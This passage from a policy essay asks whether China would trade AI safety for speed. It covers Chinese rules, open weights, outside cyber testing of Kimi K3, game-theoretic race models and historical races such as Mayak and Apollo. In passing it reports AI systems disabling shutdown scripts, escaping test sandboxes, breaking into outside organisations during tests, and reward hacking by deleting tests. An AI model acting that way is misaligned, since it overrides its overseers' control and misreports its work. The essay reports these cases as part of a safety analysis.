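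The appendix on agents is more practical. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, compares it to a personnel system. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person must approve its high-risk actions, and its operator revokes its credentials when the agent is retired. Together, these measures would make it much harder for a misbehaving agent to harm an organisation.

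In January 2026, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to prepare for risks such as "technology out of control", according to the text that the party journal Qiushi published in May. The Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao Headline reported that the speech was about future industries in general, so the warning was not about AI alone.

Xi Jinping was more specific at the World AI Conference in July. In the official English text of his speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the speech contained Xi's first known mention of loss of control (*shikong*) as a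 risk of AI specifically.

Two months later, Framework 3.0 repeated his sentence about monitoring, early warning and human control almost word for word, and its preface promises to look for answers to the four questions he asked in the speech. TC260 apparently treated his remarks as guidance, so they were more than diplomacy for foreign guests.

Analysts disagree about what Xi means by control. Chatham House says that human control in China effectively means control by party bodies such as the CAC. Arcesati doubted in July that Chinese leaders were worried about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Framework 3.0 has since weakened that doubt, at least about regulators, because it mentions models disabling their own shutdown scripts, which is a problem whoever is in charge. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, also warned on September 1 about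 frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. The party probably wants both political and technical control of AI and sees little reason to separate them.

It is harder to tell how much priority loss of control gets. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, another issue of Concordia's newsletter. Officials have since spoken about the risk more often and more prominently. On September 15, 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman called for governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards" on AI "to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

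Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives a plausible explanation in the DigiChina forum for why Beijing now talks more about safety. When Chinese models were far behind, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and concentrated on regulating applications. Now that the models are closer to the frontier, the danger seems less distant, and China also wants credibility as a global rule-maker. If Lu is right, catching up has so far made Beijing talk about safety more, but she adds that China still "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the large general models on which developers build applications.

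### What developers do voluntarily

In December 2024 Chinese companies signed safety commitments written by the AI Industry Alliance of China. The alliance's secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported that CAICT, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others presented an expanded version in July 2025 that added frontier risks and international cooperation. CAICT said it would use disclosure and testing to encourage the signatories to keep their promises.

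Neither tool lets CAICT stop a release. Companies volunteer for its safety assessments, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter. In a January 2026 report, CAICT admitted that defences against AI risks were still exploratory and that testing was getting harder. The commitments therefore show which practices Chinese companies consider respectable, but are weak evidence of what they do when a deadline is close.

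The most detailed Chinese plan for catastrophic risks is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025. It covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation, as well as AI research that runs out of human control, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. For each risk, developers set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that they should never cross. They can release a model below the yellow line as usual, with monitoring. They should add protections and restrict access if a model crosses the yellow line, and suspend development or release if it crosses the red line. In the laboratory's early tests, recent frontier models crossed some yellow lines but no red ones.

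A framework like this is useful only if someone will stop a valuable project when it crosses a red line. The laboratory and Concordia can test other developers' models, but they cannot order those developers to stop.

Some companies have recently done more on their own. Concordia AI's 2026 briefs, listed in its *AI Safety in China*, cover a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking. Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high score without doing the task, for example by deleting the tests it was told to make a program pass. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to fix this because customers don't want such an agent, so the work is less likely to disappear in a race than a precaution that only costs money.

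### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights is the most consequential safety decision many Chinese developers make. A company that keeps its model private can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and fix mistakes for all users at once. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy and train it to stop refusing such requests. TC260 acknowledges in Framework 3.0 that users may remove or weaken an open model's protections and that its developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to check how their protections work.

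Openness does have some safety benefits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Hugging Face investigated with Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2. American models had declined to help with the forensic work because of their guardrails, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). However, GLM-5.2's looser guardrails would also have helped an attacker.

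Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, was more careful with GLM-5.3 that August. It launched the model with safeguards against malicious requests, invited maintainers of open-source software to have their code scanned for flaws, and held back the weights at first. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia as saying that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying open weights. The delay gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have an unrestricted copy. Axios reports that Zhipu conceded it would be unable to control how people modified the model once the weights were out.

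The government may further restrict the release of model weights. According to Chatham House, the Financial Times reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to let foreigners download their models' weights. Arcesati notes that the motive could be fear of leaking technology, in which case Chinese users might still get the same weights with the same weaknesses. By late October China had introduced new AI export controls, but Concordia thought they did not mean the end of open weights. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

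### What outside testers have found

Two government bodies, Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the best public test of a leading Chinese model's safeguards in 2026. They examined Kimi K3 between its launch on July 16 and the planned release of its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards did not prevent the model from attempting to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws) or from attempting offensive operations.

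One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders watching for intruders, as a real network might.

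These results don't show that American safeguards work better, because the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities. The comparison therefore covered hacking skill but not willingness to refuse. The testers also ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3, because of how Moonshot hosted it. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also enforces chip controls against China, though British participation makes a slanted result less likely. The finding about Kimi K3's safeguards is still worrying, because Moonshot planned to publish the weights four days after the assessment appeared. By mid-August, Chatham House described the model as available to download.

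Concordia reported in late October that Moonshot had limited how much Kimi helps with cyberattacks. That should make casual misuse of the company's own service harder, but it would do little to prevent misuse of copies people had already downloaded.

Kimi K3 also escaped a UK AISI test environment in August. It used a configuration flaw to reach the internet and did no direct harm, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident database. The escape mostly shows that Chinese models can now get out of test environments, as American ones have. Because the flaw was in AISI's environment, the escape is weak evidence about how well Moonshot contains its own models.

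Concordia AI has a broader programme that covers both Chinese and foreign models. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform* describes how it tracks risks from hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Its first results showed that risks in all four areas had risen sharply over a year. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it said its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

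A rising index may mainly reflect more capable models, so these results don't prove that developers became more careless. Concordia also helped write the Shanghai framework and has an interest in drawing attention to the risks it covers. Its findings are still useful because it applies the same tests to both countries' models. The May result is the most relevant to this question because stopping an AI from deceiving its own testers has a less obvious commercial reward than making it refuse to help criminals, which protects the company's reputation.

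A Chinese state-linked think tank, the same one that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, has also criticised Chinese developers' protections. It tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, and it had less reason than an American agency to make Chinese companies look bad.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, grades companies' safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) grouped Zhipu with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies whose leaders had spoken more explicitly about existential risk. It found that none of them had turned this talk into plans with numbers, concrete ways to deal with failed alignment, or credible internal monitoring and control. Because the index depends heavily on what companies disclose, it can miss good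 work that a company keeps private and reward good documents that nobody follows. It also predates the agent incidents and the new Chinese policies of 2026.

### The comparison with American developers

Leading American developers generally have more detailed plans for catastrophic risks than Chinese developers do, but these plans have gaps and have not prevented serious accidents. Google DeepMind, for example, sets separate thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research and AI that could replace a whole research team. It also defines two levels of reasoning that a model might use to undermine human control, but had not yet worked out how to handle the second, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The July break-in at Hugging Face involved OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly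 configured tests. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after another agent got round its internet restrictions, the company said it would pause training and tool use for its most capable models. The nearest Chinese equivalent to these pauses was probably Zhipu's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights, which was a much smaller sacrifice. American companies have more capable agents and more money, so they have more accidents to respond to and can pause more easily. Anthropic has proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, while China relies on developers' obligations, state-backed standards and outside tests. The United States has no national equivalent of China's compulsory filing process for chatbots, although that process would have done little to prevent these accidents.

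### Which precautions cost anything?

A state in an AI race would have no reason to drop precautions that take little time and don't make its models less capable. Labelling AI-generated content is one such precaution, so dropping it would bring China's developers no closer to AGI.

Content tests and filing can delay releases, and Baidu's months-long wait to release ERNIE showed that Beijing has already accepted such delays for the sake of control. But the party has political reasons to keep these tests, and they would not slow an internal project, since the rules apply to public services.

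Tests for dangerous abilities need experts and compute. The British and American testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at their simulated network, each with up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word), so this one test could use a billion tokens. At a company short of chips, that takes compute away from paying customers and new research. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes safety among the areas where Chinese developers have to work around limited compute. The test still uses little compute compared with training a leading model, and skipping it would save days or weeks.

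Refusals make a model less useful, as American developers found when Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model for its investigation. Delaying the release of open weights also loses a company users and attention. Zhipu delayed the weights for GLM-5.3 even though an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted by eWeek, called its finances "completely unsustainable". A company in that position might skip the delay next time without any instruction from Beijing.

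China has barely begun to adopt the precautions that would significantly slow AI development. If a developer used thousands of agents to do AI research, waiting for a person to approve each high-risk action would slow the work every day. Stopping a training run whenever an agent escaped could delay it by weeks. The mandatory standard for agents, which was still being drafted in September, could be the first Chinese safety rule that a government in an AI race would badly want to relax, if it requires that kind of human approval and applies inside the labs.

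## When does a state gain by giving up safety for speed?

A state gains by cutting corners when the extra speed greatly improves its chance of winning and it would rather risk a catastrophe than come second. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this choice, and in most of them the state that is behind has more reason to be reckless than the frontrunner. That makes China, as the state behind, more likely than the frontrunner to cut corners, but only if its leaders think being first is worth a great deal. Researchers can't learn from the models what those leaders think, but they can use them to work out how much Beijing would have to value winning, and how little it would have to fear a catastrophe, for recklessness to make sense.

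### Close and hostile rivals

Much of this work builds on a model from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number representing its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

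A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. The value a team gets from a rival's safe win depends on how hostile the two are, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if enmity is 0, and regards the rival's success as no better than a disaster if it is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by 0.2. The laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least 0.2 below the leader's. If enmity is 1, the laggard gets nothing from the leader's success, so it will overtake whenever it has that much safety to give up. The leader can stay ahead only by lowering its safety to 0.2, where the laggard would need zero safety to overtake, making disaster certain. The leader then wins, with an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can stop at 0.4, and if enmity is 0.2 or less, it can keep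 complete safety. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

In this model, the frontrunner creates the danger by trying to protect a lead it never loses. Any concern about China based on the model therefore applies to the United States too.

More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. With enmity at 1 and each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and 2, the formula gives an average chance of about 42 percent for two teams and 67 percent for five. A race between two countries can resemble the five-team version if several companies in each country are also racing one another.

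### What each side knows about the other

Those figures assume that each team knows every team's capability. If the two teams each knew only their own, the chance of disaster would fall from 42 to 33 percent, because a team that sees a rival right behind it gives up more safety than one that has to guess how close its rival is. If neither team knew even its own capability, both would choose complete safety.

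Openness about capabilities can benefit less hostile rivals, however, because a leader that sees it is well ahead can take more care over safety. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 42 percent when every team's capability is known and 56 percent when each team knows only its own.

In that model, the state with the best score always wins, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck by turning scores into odds of winning. "Decisiveness" is the paper's term for how strongly a lead affects those odds. At a decisiveness of 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 has a 65 percent chance of winning, and at 20 it has an 88 percent chance. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear.

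In most of the cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues studied, a more decisive race was more dangerous, because giving up safety improved a state's odds of winning by more. Whether openness made the race safer also depended on decisiveness. In the example they plotted, open information was safer than secrecy when decisiveness was below about 6 and riskier when it was higher.

How decisive a race between the United States and China would be depends on what AGI still requires, and people disagree about that. If the Chinese policy advisers who doubt current methods are right, decisiveness is low and skipping safety tests gains little. If AGI needs only more chips and data, decisiveness is high, and the worst situation is one in which the two countries are close and know it. In a decisive race, headlines that put China only 3 percent behind could push either side to give up safety for no good reason.

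In their basic form, both models assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. That is doubtful for AI, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had won the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness add to the risk too, both sides took less care, because each side's own caution protected it less. If enmity is 0.9, neither state knows its capability, and both contribute equally to the risk, their formula lowers each state's safety level by up to 45 percent.

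### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who argue that China will never slow down often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. A promise to hold back won't work without enforcement, because each side gains by breaking it.

In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but races if it doubts the other will be. Mutual restraint is stable, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual racing is stable too, so the hard part is making each side confident enough that the other will show restraint.

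The same race can be either kind of game, depending on the stakes. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out which stakes produce which game. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk, and exactly one of them builds AGI.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that builds it first and 20 to the other. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 70 percent. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of 16, which is 20 percent of the 80-point difference between first and second place. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected loss from hasty development, which both bear, is below 16, and in a trust dilemma if it is above 16.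 If haste carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, they are in a trust dilemma only if the catastrophe would mean a loss of more than about 107 for each country, which is slightly more than AGI is worth to the winner.

On either side of that line, a country does best to accelerate if it expects its rival to. This follows from the assumption that both countries face the full danger as soon as either one accelerates, so a country that holds back alone lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. The assumption seems too pessimistic. If the careful country might still build AGI first, its caution ought to reduce the danger at least somewhat.

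Abraham and colleagues also let the race run for many rounds, with both countries earning something from ordinary AI progress until one of them builds AGI. In an example with one-year rounds, an expected gain of 16 from accelerating and a shared cost of 6 would make a single round a prisoner's dilemma. In the simplest version, each country picks one pace and keeps to it. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given year, restraint is stable as long as careful development earns each country at least 1.1 more a year than it could get by accelerating alone. If the yearly chance is 50 percent, careful development has to earn at least 10 more. Restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer because the countries have fewer years left to benefit from careful development.

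Each country could help deter the other from racing by threatening to accelerate for good if the other does so first. Suppose the stakes are the same, AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, and careful development earns each country 1 more a year than an open race would. A country would then gain by cheating only if it earned nearly 15 more in the year it broke the deal than it would in an open race. But the threat only deters cheating that the other side can detect.

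Repeating the game doesn't always make restraint easier. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play made the rivalry worse, as did the prospect of "wonder weapons" and of preemptive strikes. Root found possible conditions for cooperation after adding existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

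In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma if the assumptions of those who want to race are correct. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. A rival that shared these assumptions might attack the project's data centres before the system was finished. A system that could defeat a nuclear power could also ruin its builder if the builder lost control of it. If the builder kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their own country. A state that puts survival first should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

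In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended order clear.) On these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11 percent chance that the other will. The threshold is this low mainly because mutual restraint is worth 10. If it were worth only 3, a state would have to be at least 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back.

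Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which the United States would build superintelligence. It expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so building is the safer choice unless the chance of a Chinese project falls below 10 percent.

Their argument is weaker for a state that wants to dominate others, or whose leaders would welcome more power at home. China's leaders might fear a company or a general controlling a superintelligence, but be happy to control one themselves.

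Suppose both states could stop, so that nobody builds superintelligence, and that this outcome is worth 0 to each. A state that breaks the deal wins, which is worth 1, unless its system causes a catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk exactly cancels the gain from cheating (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0), and any higher risk makes restraint stable. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, a risk of just over 1 percent is enough. How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect this threshold, because a state can't lose to a rival that has stopped. Fear of losing does increase how much a state needs to trust its rival, but it can't turn this trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by cheating whatever the other does.

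### A worked example

Real rivals are seldom level, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allowed for that in a model of two states and superintelligence. It has five quantities:

- The **capability gap** is the frontrunner's lead, which is 0 when the two are level.
- The **winner's advantage**, W, is how much better off the first state is than the second. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 second place is as good as first.
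- The **cost of catastrophe**, C, is what both states suffer if the winner loses control of its system, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- **Uncertainty**, σ, is how easily luck can overturn a lead. When σ is small, the more capable state nearly always wins.
- The **safety level**, s, is the probability that the winner keeps control. A state can "pause", which means s = 1, or race at s = 0.85 and accept a 15 percent risk.

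A state's expected utility, the average value of its prospects, is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here r is the rival's safety level. The part before the plus sign covers the state winning, with or without control of the system, and the part after it covers the rival winning, with or without control.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival improves its odds by an amount that depends on b = (1 − s)/σ. Comparing the value of pausing with the value of racing gives two thresholds for each state, four in all. If q is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, then:

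- It joins a rival's pause if C is at least [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−b)) × q − 1.
- It pauses alone, while its rival races, if C is at least [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^b − 1) × q − 1.

With W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are:

| | Joins a pause if C is above | Pauses alone if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, no gap | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Laggard, gap of 0.3 | 3.9 | 17.8 |
| Frontrunner, gap of 0.3 | pauses at any C | pauses at any C |

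Because W is 1, defeat is worth 0. A C of 3 therefore means catastrophe is three times as far below defeat as victory is above it.

When the states are level, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. If C is below 1.6, that gain is large enough that both race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, where each should pause only if it is sure enough that the other will. It needs to be at least 79 percent sure when C is 2, but only 20 percent sure when C is 5. If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which is called Safe Harmony.

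In the fourth outcome, Subversion, one state is well ahead and pauses while the laggard races. With a gap of 0.3, the laggard has about a 5 percent chance of winning if both pause and an 18 percent chance if it races alone. Racing means giving up only a small chance of a safe win, so the laggard joins a pause only if C is above 3.9. The frontrunner does better by pausing even when the laggard races, because it still wins 82 percent of the time and doesn't put its own victory at risk. The laggard's other threshold, 17.8, doesn't matter here because the frontrunner never races.

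The word "pause" is misleading, though, because a pausing state can still win, and even when both states pause, one of them ends up with superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues' formula describes a contest in which both sides take full care. That makes it quite a good model of the safety tax but a poor model of a ban, although they present their results as a case for a moratorium.

If holding back meant that nobody built superintelligence, the simpler calculation would apply. At a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, holding back would be the better choice only if catastrophe were at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, with both measured against a halt. For evenly matched rivals, Roussel's formula gives a threshold of about 4.2, measured in the same way against a mutual pause.

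### China as the laggard

The model measures a lead on the same scale as the speed a state gains by cutting corners, so the gap of 0.3 can be compared with estimates of China's actual lag. Cutting corners gains a state 0.15 here, which means the laggard is behind by twice as much as it could gain. If skipping safety work saved China three or four months, a gap of 0.3 would roughly match its estimated lag of six to nine months.

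On these assumptions, Beijing would cut corners unless its leaders thought the drop from defeat to catastrophe was almost four times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. Leaders who expected an American superintelligence to end Communist Party rule might well think the drop to catastrophe was smaller than that, since defeat would already seem close to the worst possible outcome.

But that result assumes that the winner takes everything. If W is 0.7, the laggard's threshold falls from 3.9 to about 2.5. If W is 0.2, so that second place is worth 80 percent as much as first, the laggard has no reason to race at any C. China's published plans, which stress using AI across the economy, suggest that it believes W is fairly small. Greater uncertainty about who will win also weakens the case for racing. Doubling σ to 0.2 while keeping W at 1 lowers the laggard's threshold to about 1.9.

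A wider gap hardly changes the laggard's threshold, which never rises above 4.2, but it makes the decision less important to the laggard. At a gap of 0.45, racing alone raises its chance of winning from about 1 percent to 5 percent. The model leaves out the chips and money that a crash programme would take from the rest of the economy, and a government would probably be unwilling to divert them for so small a chance.

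*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gets a more intuitive result from a model in which states learn about a technology over time and can wait to use it until they understand its risks. A laggard waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile to the leader. If it is very hostile and fairly close, it cuts corners because that is its best chance of winning. Once it catches up, it becomes safer. For China, this would mean that being three months behind is more dangerous than being nine months behind, and may be more dangerous than being level.

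By Roussel's formula, at a gap of 0.3, the United States does better by taking full care even if China refuses to, so China's refusal to slow down does not justify American haste. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If only China races, it is under 3 percent, because China wins just 18 percent of the time and loses control in 15 percent of those cases.

This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If cutting corners saved six months and the American lead was eight months, the gap would be only 0.2, and the United States would do better to race if China was racing, unless C was above about 1.4. The result also depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. If a careless Chinese lab could cause one without winning, American caution would do less to protect everyone.

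### How far to trust the numbers

The 15 percent risk is the least well supported number in the worked example. Roussel and colleagues chose it partly because, in a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10 percent or more. Those estimates cover the danger from advanced AI as a whole and don't show how much of it a careful developer could avoid. The model assumes that a careful developer could avoid all of it.

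The model also ties risk to speed, so a 15 percent risk always adds 0.15 of capability. If racing meant a 5 percent risk and a proportionally smaller gain in speed, the threshold for joining a pause between evenly matched rivals would rise from 1.6 to 2.9, and the threshold for pausing alone would fall from 8.9 to 5.2. Any of these thresholds could easily be off by a factor of two.

Safety work may also slow developers less than the models assume, and some of it, such as DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, may even speed them up. Abraham and colleagues point out that haste could cause small accidents, and that a public backlash could then slow development. If cutting corners gained a state no speed, then under Roussel's formula it would have no reason to race at any value of C. Precautions differ in how much they slow developers down, so the temptation to skip them probably differs too.

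In both RAND's model and Roussel's, the two governments have the same view of the danger. But Washington might put C at 10 while Beijing puts it at 2, and each might misjudge the other's estimate. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite open letters, polls of Americans, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the international summits that began in Britain that year. Most of this evidence is Western and several years old, and it reveals little about the Politburo's views. Xi's call in July 2026 to keep AI under human control is more relevant, but it doesn't show how much speed he would give up. Two of the Roussel paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

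Companies and officials within a state also shape these choices, and their interests can differ from the state's. A company that builds superintelligence first would keep much of the reward, while the whole world would share the harm from a catastrophe, so its founders could find it worthwhile to race when their government would not. Roussel and colleagues note that holding US presidential elections every four years favours policies with quick benefits. Xi has no such deadline, but he depends on officials and company heads to tell him how dangerous a system is, and some of them want funding for it.

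Governments have more options than racing or taking full care. They could shorten a three-month test to two months, or keep the tests and release the model to fewer people. Roussel and colleagues expect that a middle option, if added to their model, would be the best choice only in a narrow range of circumstances, but they haven't worked it out. A laggard could also try to sabotage the frontrunner's project or steal its work, which might close the gap without making its own project less safe.

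## What did states do in earlier technology races?

States have cut corners on safety in several earlier technology races, most readily when they could hide the harm and when leaders thought the country's survival was at stake. They have also slowed down, usually after a public accident. China has done both. Famous cases tend to be disasters, though, so they are better evidence of why states cut corners than of how often they do.

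### Plutonium at Mayak

After the American attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Soviet Union hurried to build a plutonium plant at Mayak, in the southern Urals. Its first reactor started in June 1948, and the country tested a bomb in August 1949. The historian Kate Brown writes that the plant's leaders, short of money and rushing to end the American nuclear monopoly, cut corners on training, worker safety and radiation monitoring. Security officials kept workers ignorant of what the materials could do to them.

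The Soviet Union adopted radiation safety rules in 1948, but Mayak often ignored them. Between 1948 and 1958, 17,245 workers received overdoses, according to the Environment & Society Portal, an environmental history site. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* reports that the average worker's yearly dose up to 1953 was around 200 milligrays or higher, at least 40 times the average in recent decades. The *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation* attributes the exposures partly to poor equipment and partly to limited knowledge of radiation's effects.

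From 1949 Mayak also dumped liquid waste into the Techa, a river that villagers drank from. About 98 percent of the radioactivity went in between December 1949 and November 1951, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009). Most of the radioactivity therefore entered the river after the first bomb test, when the Soviet government was demanding more bombs in less time.

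Officials surveyed the river in the summer of 1951. Cochran, Norris and Suokko (1993), in *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia*, report that parts of the bank at Metlino, a village of 1,200 people, gave off 5 roentgens an hour, enough to deliver a potentially fatal dose in about four days. Nobody had warned the 124,000 people exposed along the river system. That September the plant began sending the waste to a small lake with no outlet. The authorities eventually moved about 7,500 villagers, who had by then received most of their dose.

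In September 1957 a waste tank at Mayak exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT. Some monitoring instruments had failed, and radiation was too strong for anyone to repair them. The plant also lacked the capacity to treat its contaminated cooling water, so operators cooled the tanks only periodically. Cooling failed in one unmonitored tank, and the waste dried out and heated up until it blew off a concrete lid a metre thick. Fallout reached an area where 270,000 people lived. The authorities evacuated about 10,000 of them without saying why.

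The CIA understood the accident well by 1960. American officials kept it from the public for years to protect the nuclear industry's image and to avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium works that the Soviet Union apparently used as a model for Mayak. Hanford stored its most dangerous waste in tanks from the start, but it also polluted the Columbia River. In December 1949, its operators deliberately released radioactive iodine without telling people downwind.

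Cochran and colleagues cite a study of 28,100 exposed people in the river villages that found 37 cases of leukaemia, against an expected 14 to 23, and no convincing rise in other cancers. These figures don't support Brown's claim that Mayak was a catastrophe "more deadly than a Hiroshima-style attack". But the study leaves out the plant's own workers, and nobody monitored the temporary workers, who often got the highest doses, according to a Wilson Center account of Brown's research.

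It is unclear how much time the dumping saved. Mayak opened a storage facility for its waste in 1953 and kept making plutonium for decades, so it could dispose of waste more safely without stopping production. But the leaders in Moscow, 1,400 kilometres away, got the bombs and bore almost none of the harm.

### Two spacecraft in 1967

On January 27, 1967, three American astronauts died when fire broke out in their Apollo spacecraft during a ground test. The cabin contained pure oxygen, and the pressure inside held the hatch shut. The review board's report, NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, describes what looks like a rushed programme. The contractor had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished, and 209 pages of revised test procedures came out the evening before the test. But the board blamed poor management, and its findings don't mention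 the Soviet Union or President Kennedy's deadline of reaching the Moon by the end of the decade.

NASA's managers probably thought the test was safe. They hadn't classed it as hazardous, and a committee report republished by NASA says they believed they had removed everything that could start a fire. But they had reason to know better, because a researcher had warned NASA in 1964 that even supposedly flame-proof materials would burn in pure oxygen, according to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*.

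That March, General Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, told Warsaw Radio that American haste had caused the deaths and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry. Six weeks later, Vladimir Komarov died on the first crewed flight of the Soyuz spacecraft.

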